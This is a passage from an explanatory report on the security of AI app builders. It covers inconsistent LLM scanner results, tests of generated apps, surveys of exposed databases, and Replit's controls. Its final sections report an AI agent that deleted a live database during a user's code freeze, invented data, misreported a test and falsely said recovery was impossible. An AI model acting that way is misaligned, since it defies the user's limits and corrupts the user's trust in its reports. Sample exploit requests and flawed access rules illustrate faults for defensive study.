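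The models also missed the same faults repeatedly. On the largest app, Claude Opus 4.6 at its high setting missed every listed path traversal fault in all five runs. Path traversal faults let a visitor reach files outside the folder the app is supposed to share. Five scans would have given the app's owner no more protection against these faults than one scan.

Snyk sells the scanner that produced the reference list, and acknowledges that the list isn't a complete record of the real faults. For example, all 25 model scans of one app reported an SQL injection that Snyk's scanner had missed and that Snyk now thinks is probably real. But a finding that appears in every run can also be wrong. In another app, all 25 scans reported an SQL injection in a function that printed the command without sending it to a database.

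The models also made 161 reports that weren't on Snyk's list, and 80 of them appeared in only one of five runs. An article on DZone describes running the same prompt on the same app three times and getting 3, 6 and then 11 findings. The findings were different each time, so the later runs weren't simply more thorough. Combining the results of several scans might help the clinic owner catch more real faults, but it would also give her more doubtful reports to judge.

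Inconsistent detection can also make a failed repair look successful. Suppose the agent's repairs for the XSS fault keep failing, the owner rescans after each one, and each scan independently misses the fault one time in three. She has about a 70% chance (19 in 27) of getting at least one clean result within three scans, and might reasonably publish at that point. Typing the harmless test code into the booking form again would be a safer check.

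Three runs are also too few to establish a two-in-three detection rate. A scan that finds the fault 30% of the time has about a 19% chance of catching it in exactly two of three runs, and one that finds it 95% of the time has about a 14% chance. Ten runs are more informative, but a scan with a 20% chance of finding a fault on each run still has about an 11% chance of missing it in all ten.

### Faults in newly written apps

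For *Are AI App Builders Secure?* (November 2025), OX Security asked Lovable, Base44 and Bolt each to build a simple app. All three failed the test, and OX describes the XSS faults in the generated code as trivially exploitable. It called detection by the builders' own security features "inconsistent, incomplete, or missing entirely".

Bolt hadn't responded to OX's disclosure when OX published its report. OX also objects to platforms treating faults in generated code as out of scope. It argues that a company that promises non-technical users secure code should be responsible for faults in the code its agent writes, because those users didn't write the unsafe code or choose to leave out the protection. This is a fair challenge to the division of responsibility that Lovable and Replit describe. But OX has a commercial interest in the problem, and its report ends by promoting VibeSec, its product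 for preventing insecure AI-generated code.

The security startup Tenzai got a very different result for XSS. In December 2025 it compared the coding tools Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Devin and Replit, of which only Replit is an app builder. Each tool built the same three apps, which Digital Today describes as a shop, a forum and a file-sharing site. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports that Tenzai found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 apps, but no exploitable XSS or SQL injection.

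The abstract of an October 2026 talk, published by AppSec Day Israel (2026), helps explain this. For database searches, the tools consistently used commands that treat a visitor's text only as data. They often failed to clean up visitors' text, but they used the web frameworks properly, which kept the text from running as code. `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` removes this protection. OX's advice to clean all "user-generated HTML" suggests that its app displayed visitors' formatting, so the two tests' results may differ mainly because the testers asked for different features. For example, a builder could write a safe forum and then introduce an XSS fault when the owner asks for bold text.

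The tools in Tenzai's test did much worse at authorization, which means deciding what each user may do. They handled basic rules reasonably well but struggled with more complex ones, even though the prompts gave clear and detailed guidance. This is a concern for the clinic owner, whose patients, receptionist and accountant all need different access. The owner still needs to write out those rules, but the test suggests that the tool may not implement them correctly.

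Business logic failed for a different reason. The prompts didn't say that order quantities had to be positive. A person building a shop would probably assume this, but a tool that follows the request literally may not enforce it. Four of the five tools allowed negative orders. Digital Today identifies Codex as the exception, so Replit was one of the four. Three of the tools also let users create products with a negative price. In the clinic's app, a similar mistake could let a patient book a negative number of appointments and receive a deposit instead of paying one.

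All five tools also produced a server-side request forgery fault, which lets an attacker make the app's server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. Tenzai had deliberately included a feature prone to this mistake. For example, the clinic might let patients paste a link to a photo of their insurance card, which its server would then fetch. An attacker could paste the address of an internal service instead, and the server might fetch private data from it.

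Tenzai was most concerned about protections that the tools almost never tried to add. These included limits on repeated login attempts, without which an attacker could keep guessing a patient's password, and defenses against other websites sending requests through a signed-in user's browser.

Tenzai used several static analysis tools, two AI agents that tested the running apps, and a human check of every finding, so its count is more reliable than an unchecked list of scanner alerts. However, Tenzai sells AI security testing, and one of the two agents was its own. The test also assessed the code that the coding tools wrote, so it doesn't show whether Replit's own scans would have caught the faults before publication.

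### Asking for a secure app

OX found that asking for a "secure" app didn't solve the problem. It recommends specific instructions instead, such as telling the builder to clean all user-generated HTML with DOMPurify, a library that removes dangerous code from formatted text. This advice is useful to a developer, but the clinic owner would have to know about the fault and the library to write that instruction, and she would need another one for every other kind of fault.

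Tenzai tried three remedies with its original prompts. It added general security instructions, had an agent study the prompt and add security requirements before the build, and had the coding agent review its own finished work. According to the talk abstract, these solved many of the problems but not all.

Adding requirements before the build seems the most promising of these approaches for app-builder users. An agent could turn "let patients cancel online" into a plan that lets only the patient who made a booking, or the receptionist, cancel it. The owner could check that rule without reading code. She would find it much harder to judge an agent's review of its own work, and Feng's results suggest that asking for such a review in general terms can produce inconsistent answers.

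### A publishing gate tested on planted faults

In *VibeGuard*, Xie (2026) tested a scanner that runs just before publication and blocks a release if it finds serious problems. VibeGuard was a response to an accident in March 2026, when Anthropic published a version of Claude Code with a source map, a debugging file that links compiled code to the original. The source map contained about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's original code. The code worked correctly, but a packaging rule that should have excluded the file was missing or incomplete.

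Xie built eight small projects to test VibeGuard. Seven contained planted faults, such as exposed source maps, hardcoded secrets and loosely specified packages, and one was clean. VibeGuard blocked the seven faulty projects and passed the clean one under all three of its policies. Xie reports 100% recall, meaning the tool missed none of the planted kinds of fault. Precision, the share of detections that were correct, was 89.47%.

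These percentages come from small counts. Xie reports 17 correct detections, 2 false alarms, no misses and 21 correct negatives. That makes 40 results, apparently one for each of five categories of fault in each of eight projects. The recall figure therefore seems to show that VibeGuard found problems in every category where Xie had planted them, though it may not have found every individual fault. Both false alarms concerned missing packaging rules that Xie hadn't counted as a main fault in those projects, so the warnings may still have been useful.

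One clean project can't show how often the gate would wrongly block a healthy app, because a gate that blocked half of them would still have a 50% chance of letting this one through.

Xie designed both VibeGuard and the faults used to test it, and advises treating the recall figure as an upper limit until someone tests the tool on real projects. VibeGuard checks software packages, not hosted apps with live databases, so an app could pass every check and still leave its patient table open to the public.

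The test supports VibeGuard's design choice of checking the files about to be released. A scanner that checked only the code developers had written would probably have missed Anthropic's source map, because the build created that file later. VibeGuard's check also doesn't depend on the user reading the code. The same reasoning applies to scanning an app's finished bundle.

### Small samples and superseded versions

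Holmes and McLaughlin report in *Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws* that Tenzai originally wanted to find out which tool was best for security. The results don't support a ranking. A blog post on xhack-net lists 13 vulnerabilities each for Cursor, Codex and Replit, 14 for Devin and 16 for Claude Code. With only three apps per tool, a difference of three vulnerabilities could easily disappear if the tools built the apps again. The talk abstract gives the total as 70 instead of 69, which doesn't affect this conclusion.

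Counting vulnerabilities also gives a minor fault the same weight as one that exposes every patient. 21CTO's *Do AI Coding Agents Introduce Critical Security Flaws?* reports severe vulnerabilities in the output of Claude Code, Devin and Codex. Replit isn't among them, but three apps are too few to conclude that Replit generally avoids severe faults.

Repeated builds would help separate differences between tools from chance. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested two developer tools in two code repositories, three times for each combination. They ran 33 fixed attack tests on the finished code, and they attribute most of the difference in the headline scores to the web frameworks. If the same is true of app builders, the framework a platform chooses for its users may matter more for security than the model that writes the code.

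Testing each change an agent makes could show when a fault first appears. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test in which DryRun Security had three coding agents build two apps and scanned every submitted change. None of the three agents was an app builder. The same kind of test on an app builder could show whether the clinic's app was safe until the owner asked for online cancellation. DryRun, like Tenzai, has a commercial interest in finding faults.

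*Vibe Coding Security Risks* (Hofesh, 2025) covers apps made with several app builders and warns that small logic gaps can reach the public because traditional scans often don't catch them early enough. Hofesh wrote it for Bright Security, which is also a security company. The test dates from November 2025, like OX's, and the builders have changed considerably since then.

Replit released Security Agent in April 2026, after both Tenzai's comparison and Feng's paper. Hyrax's *When the Fix Is Another Agent* (2026) dates the launch of Replit's simulated attacks to August 17, 2026. The clinic owner therefore can't use the older results to judge how well Replit's current scans work. The added checks alone don't show that the results have improved.

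Bolt now has a security agent that users run when they are ready to publish. According to Bolt's undated *Security belongs in the platform, not in your backlog*, the agent looks for problems such as broken access control and exposed secrets, then fixes what it finds in one pass. Users get a short summary of the fixes instead of a full report. This could help people who wouldn't understand a list of 50 findings, but the clinic owner can't learn from the summary what the agent missed. Bolt promises that the app then "publishes, secured" but gives no detection rate to support this.

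Someone could test that promise by repeating OX's request on the current versions of Lovable, Base44 and Bolt, building the app several times on each and running every scan more than once. The test should include an authorization fault as well as XSS, and the person choosing the faults shouldn't work for a company that sells a scanner.

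## Surveys of published apps and the platforms' own counts

The apps in controlled tests hold no real patients' data. Surveys of published apps do involve real data, but they find only the faults that got past every check, while the platforms' own counts include only the faults the platforms stopped. The survey with the largest consequences began with a single site in March 2025 and led to CVE-2025-48757, the vulnerability catalogue entry for weak access rules in sites built with Lovable.

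### How the open tables came to light

Palmer (2025) gives the fullest account in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*. Palmer worked in developer relations at Replit, a Lovable competitor. On March 20, 2025, he examined Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. Its pages requested data directly from a Supabase database. When he altered one of those requests, the database returned the whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses.

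The clinic's booking page could have the same fault. To grey out the slots that are taken, the page might send this request:

```
GET /rest/v1/bookings?select=start_time
```

Any visitor can see the request in the browser's developer tools and change the end of it:

```
GET /rest/v1/bookings?select=*
```

The asterisk selects every column. Because the table has no access rule, the reply includes names, phone numbers and reasons for visits. The page never displays this data, so the owner could use the page for months without noticing a problem.

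The fault in Linkable was the missing row-level security on its users table. Palmer first suspected an exposed key, but the key in the site's pages was the publishable one, which is meant to be there. Replacing the key would not fix such a fault, because the new key would open the same table. Palmer reported the problem on X. By his account, Lovable denied it, then deleted its posts and took the site down. Linkable later came back with a $2 fee.

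The next day, Palmer and his colleague Kody Low checked how common the fault was. They took their sample from Lovable Launched, a showcase of projects built with Lovable, and could get the full list because the showcase's own database also lacked RLS. Their script opened each project's homepage, recorded the requests the page sent to outside services, changed each request to ask for all the data, and resent it. Palmer counted 303 inadequately protected endpoints (addresses that return data to a program) in 170 of the 1,645 projects, or 10.3%.

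The true share was probably higher. The script checked only homepages, without signing in, so it would have missed a patient table that the clinic's app reads only after login. Some of the 1,645 projects presumably had no database, and leaving those out would raise the percentage. However, some tables are meant to be public, such as a list of opening hours, and Palmer doesn't explain how the script distinguished these from leaks. His examples do include tables of users, transactions and subscriptions, which hardly anyone would publish on purpose.

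Other endpoints on his list, such as `get_gemini_api_key` and `refresh-ebay-token`, gave out secrets. Attackers needed only the publishable key to take the owners' keys to paid services, among other things, so accounts that describe CVE-2025-48757 as a leak of administrator keys are wrong. At least two of the listed endpoints were server functions, which RLS doesn't protect.

Palmer's employer stood to gain from the finding, but a software engineer made it independently. In April, he posted on X that he had broken into several sites from Lovable's recommendation page. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that it took him 47 minutes to find personal debt amounts, home addresses and API keys.

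### Why a rule can exist and still be wrong

Lovable 2.0 introduced a security scan on April 24, 2025. According to Palmer, the scan checked only whether an RLS rule existed, not whether it suited the app.

Palmer tested Linkable again on May 24, when it was a paid site that a Lovable employee maintained. Row-level security (RLS) now appeared to work for signed-in users. But when he removed the part of his request that identified him as signed in, the database treated him as an anonymous visitor and let him read everything. He could also write to the table, and he added a record marked "paid" without going through Stripe.

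Palmer didn't publish Linkable's rules, but these two would have a similar effect on the clinic's bookings:

```
create policy "patients see their own" on bookings
  for select to authenticated
  using (user_id = auth.uid());

create policy "guests can book" on bookings
  for all to anon
  using (true);
```

The first rule is correct. The agent might have added the second when the owner asked to let people book without an account. That rule should have allowed guests only to add a booking, but `for all` also lets them read, change and delete every booking in the table. A scan that checks only whether RLS exists would pass this table. The owner would probably miss the fault too if she tested the app while signed in, because a signed-in patient sees only one appointment.

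A rule can also give the right people access and still expose too much, because RLS allows or refuses access to whole rows. If the clinic lets anonymous visitors read the bookings table to see which slots are free, they can also read the patients' names in the same rows. Palmer's technical advisory recommends separate tables in such cases, so the clinic would keep time slots in one and patients' details in another. To detect this fault, a scanner has to identify which columns are private as well as who can read the table.

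Lovable acknowledged part of the problem in *Secure Vibe Coding*, published on June 9, 2025. The company said that its scan used Supabase's Security Advisor, which checks a database for common mistakes, and sometimes missed incorrect setups. It had also added an AI reviewer that analyzed the entire app, including the database. Lovable's current automatic check also flags rules that give everyone access, so it would probably catch the guest rule above. Lovable still warns that a combination of tables and rules can expose data even when each rule looks fine on its own.

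Some security specialists would avoid the problem by not letting browsers access the database directly. Alex Stamos, then security chief at SentinelOne, told Albergotti that an app should decide what each user may see and then fetch only that. He thought direct access could work, but called the odds of setting it up correctly "extremely low". But his alternative can take a lot of computing power. When he was at Facebook, working out what each user could see took more than anything else. The clinic's server functions would also need correct checks, which the functions on Palmer's list apparently lacked.

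### What Lovable disputed

Palmer emailed Lovable on March 21, 2025, and Lovable confirmed receipt three days later. He says he got no further answer. On April 14 he sent a formal notice that gave the company 45 days, and he published his findings on May 29.

Lovable's public statements during this period were inconsistent. In April, according to Albergotti, the company told users on X that a site built with Lovable was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", but in the same thread it suggested that a person review apps with sensitive data. After Palmer published, Lovable conceded that its security was not yet where the company wanted it to be.

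The official record, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), is labeled "Disputed". It is in a database maintained by NIST, the US standards agency. The original description of May 30 had no such note, according to OpenCVE, a site that tracks changes to these records. The severity score of 9.3 dates from that first version, and NIST has not added its own score.

Lovable objects that customers are responsible for their own apps' data. That objection concerns who should have restricted access to the tables and doesn't affect Palmer's measurements. Albergotti thinks a company that makes building tools could reasonably decline responsibility for what people build, but he criticizes Lovable for promising security while assigning the work to its customers.

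Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, argued that novices can't be expected to audit low-level security settings, and that a tool that makes publishing easy should also guard against accidental exposure. He was criticizing a rival, but his standard is sensible and also applies to Replit, which makes its own users responsible for deciding who can access what.

The official entry covers sites generated up to April 15, 2025, but Palmer's advisory lists every version of Lovable as affected and none as fixed, and warns that later projects may have the same fault. A new scan before publication doesn't protect a site whose owner never publishes again, because an open table stays open until someone corrects its rules. Palmer also complained that Lovable hadn't notified the affected users.

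### Escape's survey of 5,600 apps

According to its *Methodology*, the security company Escape analyzed more than 5,600 publicly available apps in a broader survey in 2025. It found over 2,000 vulnerabilities, more than 400 exposed secrets and 175 instances of personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers.

Escape started with about 4,000 apps from Lovable's showcase. It added others from Reddit posts, the web addresses of several app builders, and Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected systems. The initial collection included only 449 apps from Create.xyz, about 159 from Base44, and fewer from Bolt and Vibe Studio. The results therefore mostly describe Lovable apps that their owners had promoted or that were easy to find.

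Escape also counts 14,600 "assets", which include the 5,600 web apps, 6,500 hosts, 1,280 interfaces for other programs and 1,103 descriptions of those interfaces. One app could easily account for several assets, so dividing the number of vulnerabilities by 14,600 would not give a rate per app. Dividing it by 5,600 would not give the share of apps affected either, because one app can have several vulnerabilities.

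To confirm its findings, Escape discarded strings that only resembled keys and, where it considered this legal and ethical, tested the rest with harmless requests. It repeated suspicious requests without the sign-in token to see whether the app still answered. Researchers then checked a sample by hand. These checks make the count more trustworthy than raw scanner output, but Escape doesn't give the sample's error rate.

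It's also unclear how many of the 400 secrets were dangerous, because Escape's methodology doesn't break down the total by type of key. Escape found Supabase secret keys in browser code and treated them as critical, but it also lists anonymous Supabase tokens, which are designed to be public, among the "exposed" items it looked for.

For legal and ethical reasons, the scans avoided destructive actions and attacks that might disrupt an app, so Escape calls its results lower-bound estimates. This particularly affects faults that let strangers change data, because testing whether anyone can delete a clinic's bookings could delete real ones. Escape also excluded sites it could identify as educational or health-related, so the clinic's app would not have been in the sample. The medical records it found presumably came from apps that didn't look like health services.

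Some secondary accounts say Escape sampled 1,400 apps and found security issues in 65% and at least one critical vulnerability in 58%. None of these figures appears in Escape's methodology. The two percentages exactly match those in Andrei's *I Scanned 100 Vibe-Coded Apps for Security. I Found 318 Vulnerabilities*, which reports a scan of 100 public code repositories, so someone may have mixed up the two scans.

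Andrei's results also have problems, and he was promoting his own scanner, VibeWrench. He rates missing protection against forged requests as critical and reports it in 70% of the apps, which contradicts his figure of 58% for apps with a critical vulnerability. He also found Supabase credentials in 10 of 38 Lovable repositories, but Lovable normally keeps the publishable key in the repository. He identifies only one of these cases as the secret key, which is far more dangerous.

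### Why later surveys range from 6% to 98%

Surveys from 2026 give very different impressions of how many apps are unsafe, mainly because they count different faults in different samples.

The highest figure comes from Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026). Symbiotic started with 65,643 web addresses and kept only apps that used Supabase. The 98% includes apps whose worst finding was minor, so it doesn't mean that nearly every app was leaking data. About half of the 6,185 findings were rated low or informational, and 173 apps (16%) had a critical one.

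Lederer's *We scanned 1,764 vibe-coded apps. 453 had critical vulnerabilities* gives a much lower figure for open tables alone, at 7% of Lovable apps and 6% of Bolt apps. These percentages need some caution because the text describes 1,003 apps and 190 critical findings, which doesn't match the title.

Lederer also found two Replit apps in which anyone could read other people's records by changing a number in the address. One app exposed bookings and the other exposed health-related records. If the clinic's app had this fault and showed one patient's booking at `/api/bookings/211`, a stranger could change 211 to 212 and read the next patient's. A survey that tested only Supabase tables would miss both faults.

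Researchers with access to an app's code can find more than an outside scan can. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports at least one vulnerability in 182 of 200 audited apps, or 91%. The smallest apps averaged 2.13 vulnerabilities and the largest 12.38, but the number per 1,000 lines of code fell from 0.85 to 0.22. Each new feature gives the clinic's owner more places to check, even though it may not make the code worse.

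| Survey | Sample | Fault counted | Share of apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer, 2025 | 1,645 showcased Lovable projects | Poorly protected endpoint reached from the homepage | 10.3% |
| Escape, 2025 | 5,600 apps, mostly from Lovable | Several kinds of vulnerability | Not given |
| Symbiotic Security, 2026 | 1,072 apps that use Supabase | Any finding | 98% |
| Symbiotic Security, 2026 | The same apps | Critical finding | 16% |
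| Lederer | 1,003 apps from several platforms | Open database table | 7% on Lovable, 6% on Bolt |
| *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, 2026 | Code of 200 apps | Any vulnerability | 91% |

The 10.3% and 7% figures are hard to compare because Palmer tested showcased projects while Lederer covered a wider range of apps, and the two may have defined an open table differently. Lovable's checks may well have contributed to the lower figure, but measuring a change would require repeating one method on a comparable sample.

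The largest survey, by the security firm Red Access, looked mainly for apps that were open to anyone. The firm told Axios (*AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*, 2026) that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of them containing sensitive corporate data. WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* instead describes the 5,000 as apps with virtually no security, around 40% of which exposed sensitive data. That would be about 2,000 apps, less than half the number in Axios. Dividing either number by 380,000 wouldn't give a reliable rate for apps, because that total counts assets, which may not all be apps.

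The exposed material varied greatly in importance. Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026) mentions a hospital app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, but also someone's plans for a vacation in Belgium. Unlike Palmer, visitors to many of these apps didn't need to alter a request; they only needed the web address. Some of the other apps accepted any email address as a login. If the clinic's staff app let anyone create an account, a rule that showed the bookings to every signed-in user wouldn't keep them private.

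### What the platforms count as blocked

Vercel and Lovable have published counts of faults they stopped. Vercel's *When code is written by AI, secure defaults must be the foundation* reported that v0 had blocked more than 17,000 deployments in 30 days because of exposed secrets, and over 100,000 insecure deployments since its launch. Vercel described each of those 100,000 as a prevented security incident.

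That claim goes too far, because the keys v0 blocked most often included publishable types. Besides Google Maps and reCAPTCHA, Vercel names EmailJS and PostHog, which also issue keys for use in the browser. Blocking a Google Maps key can still be useful if the owner hasn't restricted where it works, since a stranger could copy it and run up charges. But if the key for the map on the clinic's booking page is properly restricted, publishing that key isn't an incident.

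Other blocks were clearly more serious. Vercel reports that over a thousand people nearly exposed their Supabase backend and database keys, and another thousand nearly exposed keys to AI services such as OpenAI and Gemini. These are counts of people, while the 17,000 is a count of deployments, so we can't use them to work out what fraction of the blocks were serious. For example, if the clinic's agent tried to publish the same faulty page five times, it could add five to the total even though only one app was at risk.

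Vercel says in one passage that it blocked all 17,000 deployments because of exposed secrets. In another, it calls them "insecure deployments" and says the common causes include server addresses that respond without a sign-in, so it isn't certain that every block involved an exposed secret.

In June 2025, Lovable reported blocking around 1,200 private API keys a day from going directly into code. That is about 36,000 in 30 days, roughly twice Vercel's monthly figure. The comparison means little because Lovable counted keys at an earlier stage, before they entered a project, and many of those projects might never have been published. Lovable's total would also rise if more people pasted keys into requests, even if published apps became no safer.

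A later Lovable figure counts something different: projects blocked for breaking its policies, for instance by spreading malware or impersonating another company. *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security* (Andriushchenko, 2025) reports that Lovable blocked about 1,000 of these a day, and that its staff had also taken down more than 300 sites in two weeks. These measures protect the public from people who misuse Lovable, but they don't protect the clinic owner from an honest mistake in her own app.

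### The missing denominators

A count of blocked deployments means little without the number of deployments the platform checked. The 17,000 blocks would be 10% of deployments if v0 users had attempted 170,000 that month, but only 0.1% if they had attempted 17 million. Even with that total, the percentage would show only how often v0 blocked a deployment, because nobody counted the leaks it missed.

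Surveys have the opposite gap, since an app that a platform stopped never enters the sample. Suppose three app builders each have 10,000 apps ready to publish, and every blocked app stays offline:

| | Builder A | Builder B | Builder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps with a leaked key | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 |
| Leaks blocked | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Leaks that go live | 100 | 2,100 | 100 |
| Share of leaks caught | 90% | 30% | 0% |
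| Share of live apps with a leak | 1.1% | 23% | 1.0% |

Platforms A and B could both advertise 900 blocked leaks, even though B lets through 21 times as many as A. A survey of live apps would quickly reveal B's extra leaks, but it would find almost no difference between A and C. A's agent often leaks keys, but a good detector catches them, while C's agent rarely leaks them and C has no detector. If A's detector failed for a week, A's users would be in far more danger than C's.

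Calculating the share of leaks caught requires counts of both blocked and missed leaks for the same platform, period and type of fault. The published counts don't meet this condition. Vercel's count is for v0 and mostly concerns secrets. Palmer measured access to data in Lovable projects before Lovable introduced its scan, and Escape combined several types of fault in a sample mostly from Lovable.

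The platforms are much better placed than outside researchers to fill the gap. Lovable already gives administrators on its Business and Enterprise plans a security overview of their projects, including those that have never been checked. If it ran its current checks on a random sample of all published apps and had people confirm the results, it could report how many leaks its earlier checks had missed. It could also separate owners who published despite seeing a warning from those who received none.

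## The deletion of a live database by Replit's agent, and the controls that followed

In July 2025, Replit's agent erased the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people who start software businesses. He recovered the data, and Replit then blocked its agent from changing live databases directly. The agent can still destroy live records indirectly, mainly by making changes that take effect when the owner next publishes the app.

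### From prototype to deletion

Lemkin began posting about the project on X on July 11 (Gil, *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*). The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) covers his later posts. On July 12, he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. By July 17, three and a half days into his latest project, he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan, and he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used.

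Then he began complaining that the agent was hiding faults by inventing data and reports, and that it had misreported a unit test (an automatic check of one small part of the code). Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* dates his complaints about invented data and overwritten code to the eighth day, before he discovered the deletion.

Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the app. Software teams can enforce a freeze by removing people's permission to submit changes, but Lemkin's consisted of written instructions. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) quotes a message in which the agent cited two of these instructions from the project's `replit.md` file. The agent was to make no more changes without explicit permission and to show all proposed changes first.

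The agent deleted the production database anyway. In a July 18 post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Lemkin wrote that he had spent the previous day improving the app's core pages before the deletion. The agent listed the losses as records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, because Replit's rollback didn't cover databases and the agent had destroyed every version. But rollback restored the data. Lemkin resumed work on July 19. The next day he wrote that there was no way to enforce a code freeze on platforms like Replit, and by his account the agent broke his freeze again seconds later.

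The 4,000 fictional users that LatestLY mentions alongside the deletion aren't good evidence that the agent tried to hide it by replacing the lost records. Lemkin was already complaining about invented data before the deletion. He described the fictional users in a later video, and The Register lists them among the agent's other errors without giving a date.

### What the agent's confession can establish

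Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed on July 20 that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and called this unacceptable. Both parties therefore agree that the deletion happened, but many of the details come from the agent.

The agent reported that it had run `npm run db:push`, which starts whatever script the project has saved as `db:push`. Such a script may well use drizzle-kit, a tool that compares the database structure described in an app's code with the actual database. According to *Production-safe migrations*, a lesson in an online programming course, the tool's `push` command applies the differences without producing a file to review. If the code no longer described the table of executives, the command could delete it.

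This would explain how a routine-looking command wiped live data, but it isn't confirmed. The Stack points out that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The record counts first appeared in the agent's messages, and SaaStr may have taken them from there when it later gave the same numbers.

The agent also claimed that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. Only the empty results could be checked against query logs. A language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it describes the actual cause.

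Lemkin's questions also suggested some of the agent's answers. Tom's Hardware quotes him asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?", and the agent's confession used almost the same words. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke notes that Lemkin had the agent write a groveling apology to Replit's support staff, and advises users not to force such admissions.

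SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but the agent admitted it when Lemkin asked. The agent's false claim about rollback doesn't prove that it intended to deceive. Masad's simpler explanation was that the agent didn't have access to the right internal documentation.

The subject of Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters is uncertain. SaaStr says they concerned the code freeze, while The Register quotes his remark about them just after describing the fictional people. In either case, repeating the warning did not make it enforceable.

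### The control missing at each step

| What the agent did | Basis for the claim | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported a test | Lemkin's posts | A result taken directly from the testing software |
| Changed code during the freeze | Lemkin's posts | A mode without editing tools |
| Deleted live data | Lemkin and Masad | A separate production database, or an approval gate before the command |
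| Ruled out recovery | Lemkin's posts | Access to Replit's documentation on restoring data |

A separate production database would have protected the data even if Lemkin didn't understand what `db:push` would do, while an approval gate would have helped only if he did. SaaStr admits that it had never realized the app's preview and live versions used the same database.

### Backups and the user's trust in the agent

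The Stack calls the affair a storm in a teacup. It considers "production" a grand word for a quickly built pet project and suggests that Lemkin should have read the documentation, which explained that a rollback also reversed database changes. Two months before the deletion, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) described how each saved version of a Replit app included its data. Soto wrote it for Neon, which then hosted Replit's databases.

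Hackaday's claim that Replit had no rollback and that Lemkin had lost everything was therefore wrong. Lemkin told Fortune that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's statement about the lost data.

The damage was reversible, as the sceptics say, but it's harder to blame the user for believing the agent when it said otherwise. Someone who can't program does most of their work on the platform by talking to its agent. If the agent told the clinic owner that her patient table was permanently lost, she might start retyping it from paper records while a usable backup expired.

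Having backups also doesn't justify giving the agent access to live data. According to SaaStr, Replit apps at the time normally used one database for both testing and real customers, so the same command could have emptied a busy shop's database tables.

### What Replit changed

Masad announced most of the changes on July 20. The most important was separating development and production databases, which Replit introduced in beta for new apps and later extended to others. With separate databases, the command that wiped Lemkin's data would have emptied only the development copy.

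Older apps took longer to protect. Development databases created before December 4, 2025, were on Neon, and their owners had to turn on a separate production database in the publishing settings. Replit warns that some published apps may still use one database for both development and production. An owner can check by comparing the two connection strings, which include the database address. If the part of the address that starts with `ep-` is the same in both, the app may still be sharing one database.

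Replit's instructions for moving such an app include copying its data into a new production database. Copies of an app could also share the original's database until Replit shut down those shared databases on June 8, 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's case.

Masad also promised a planning mode. Replit's current Plan mode would have let Lemkin ask questions during the freeze without prompting changes, but SaaStr doubted that such a mode could enforce a freeze. That doubt still seems justified, because a user can leave Plan mode with one click. An enforced freeze would have to apply to every session and background task until an authorized person lifted it.

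Replit also said it would make the agent search the company's documentation. This should reduce false statements about features such as rollback, but the model can still misread what it finds, so an owner who has lost data should check the recovery screen herself.

### How snapshots make restoration fast

Copying a large database every few minutes would be slow and expensive, so Neon uses copy-on-write, which stores new versions of only the parts that change.

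A database keeps its rows in blocks called pages. Suppose the clinic's database fills 1,000 pages and the agent deletes some bookings, which changes 12 pages. The system writes new versions of those pages and keeps the old ones. A snapshot from before the deletion is essentially a list of the page versions that were current then. It shares 988 pages with the present database, so the only extra pages it needs are the 12 old ones. To restore the bookings, the system switches back to the old list instead of copying 1,000 pages.

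Soto describes what happened in 2025 when a Replit user previewed an earlier version of an app:

1. Replit asked Neon for a branch, meaning a separate version of the database, as it stood at the time of the checkpoint.
2. Neon started a temporary connection for the preview, so anything the user changed there stayed out of the live database.
3. Replit loaded the matching code and the agent's memory from the same moment.

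If the user rolled back, the branch replaced the current database. The old pages take up storage, so a service can't keep them forever. Neon typically kept seven days of history at the time.

Replit uses a related method for project files. In *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, Brewster and Chávez describe virtual disks, backed by Google's cloud storage, that the system can copy almost instantly.

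Replit's checkpoints now save the project's files, settings, conversation with the agent and development database. The agent creates them automatically, for example when it finishes a feature or before it tries to fix a critical problem. As of June 2026, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects "Database" under "Additional rollback options". This protects recent data when an owner only wants to undo a change to a page's design. But an owner who expects a rollback to bring back deleted test data, as it did for Lemkin's records, could restore only the code and conclude that the data is gone.

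A checkpoint rollback never restores the production database, which has its own recovery tool. The rollback does return the conversation with the agent to its earlier state, so if the clinic owner told the agent after the checkpoint never to delete bookings, she should probably repeat that instruction.

### A deleted column that reaches production

As of October 2026, structural changes the agent makes in development still reach production when the owner publishes. Suppose the clinic owner asks the agent to remove the insurance number from the booking form. The agent takes the field off the form and also deletes the column from the development database, which contains three invented bookings. Publishing could then produce this command:

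```
alter table bookings drop column insurance_number;
```

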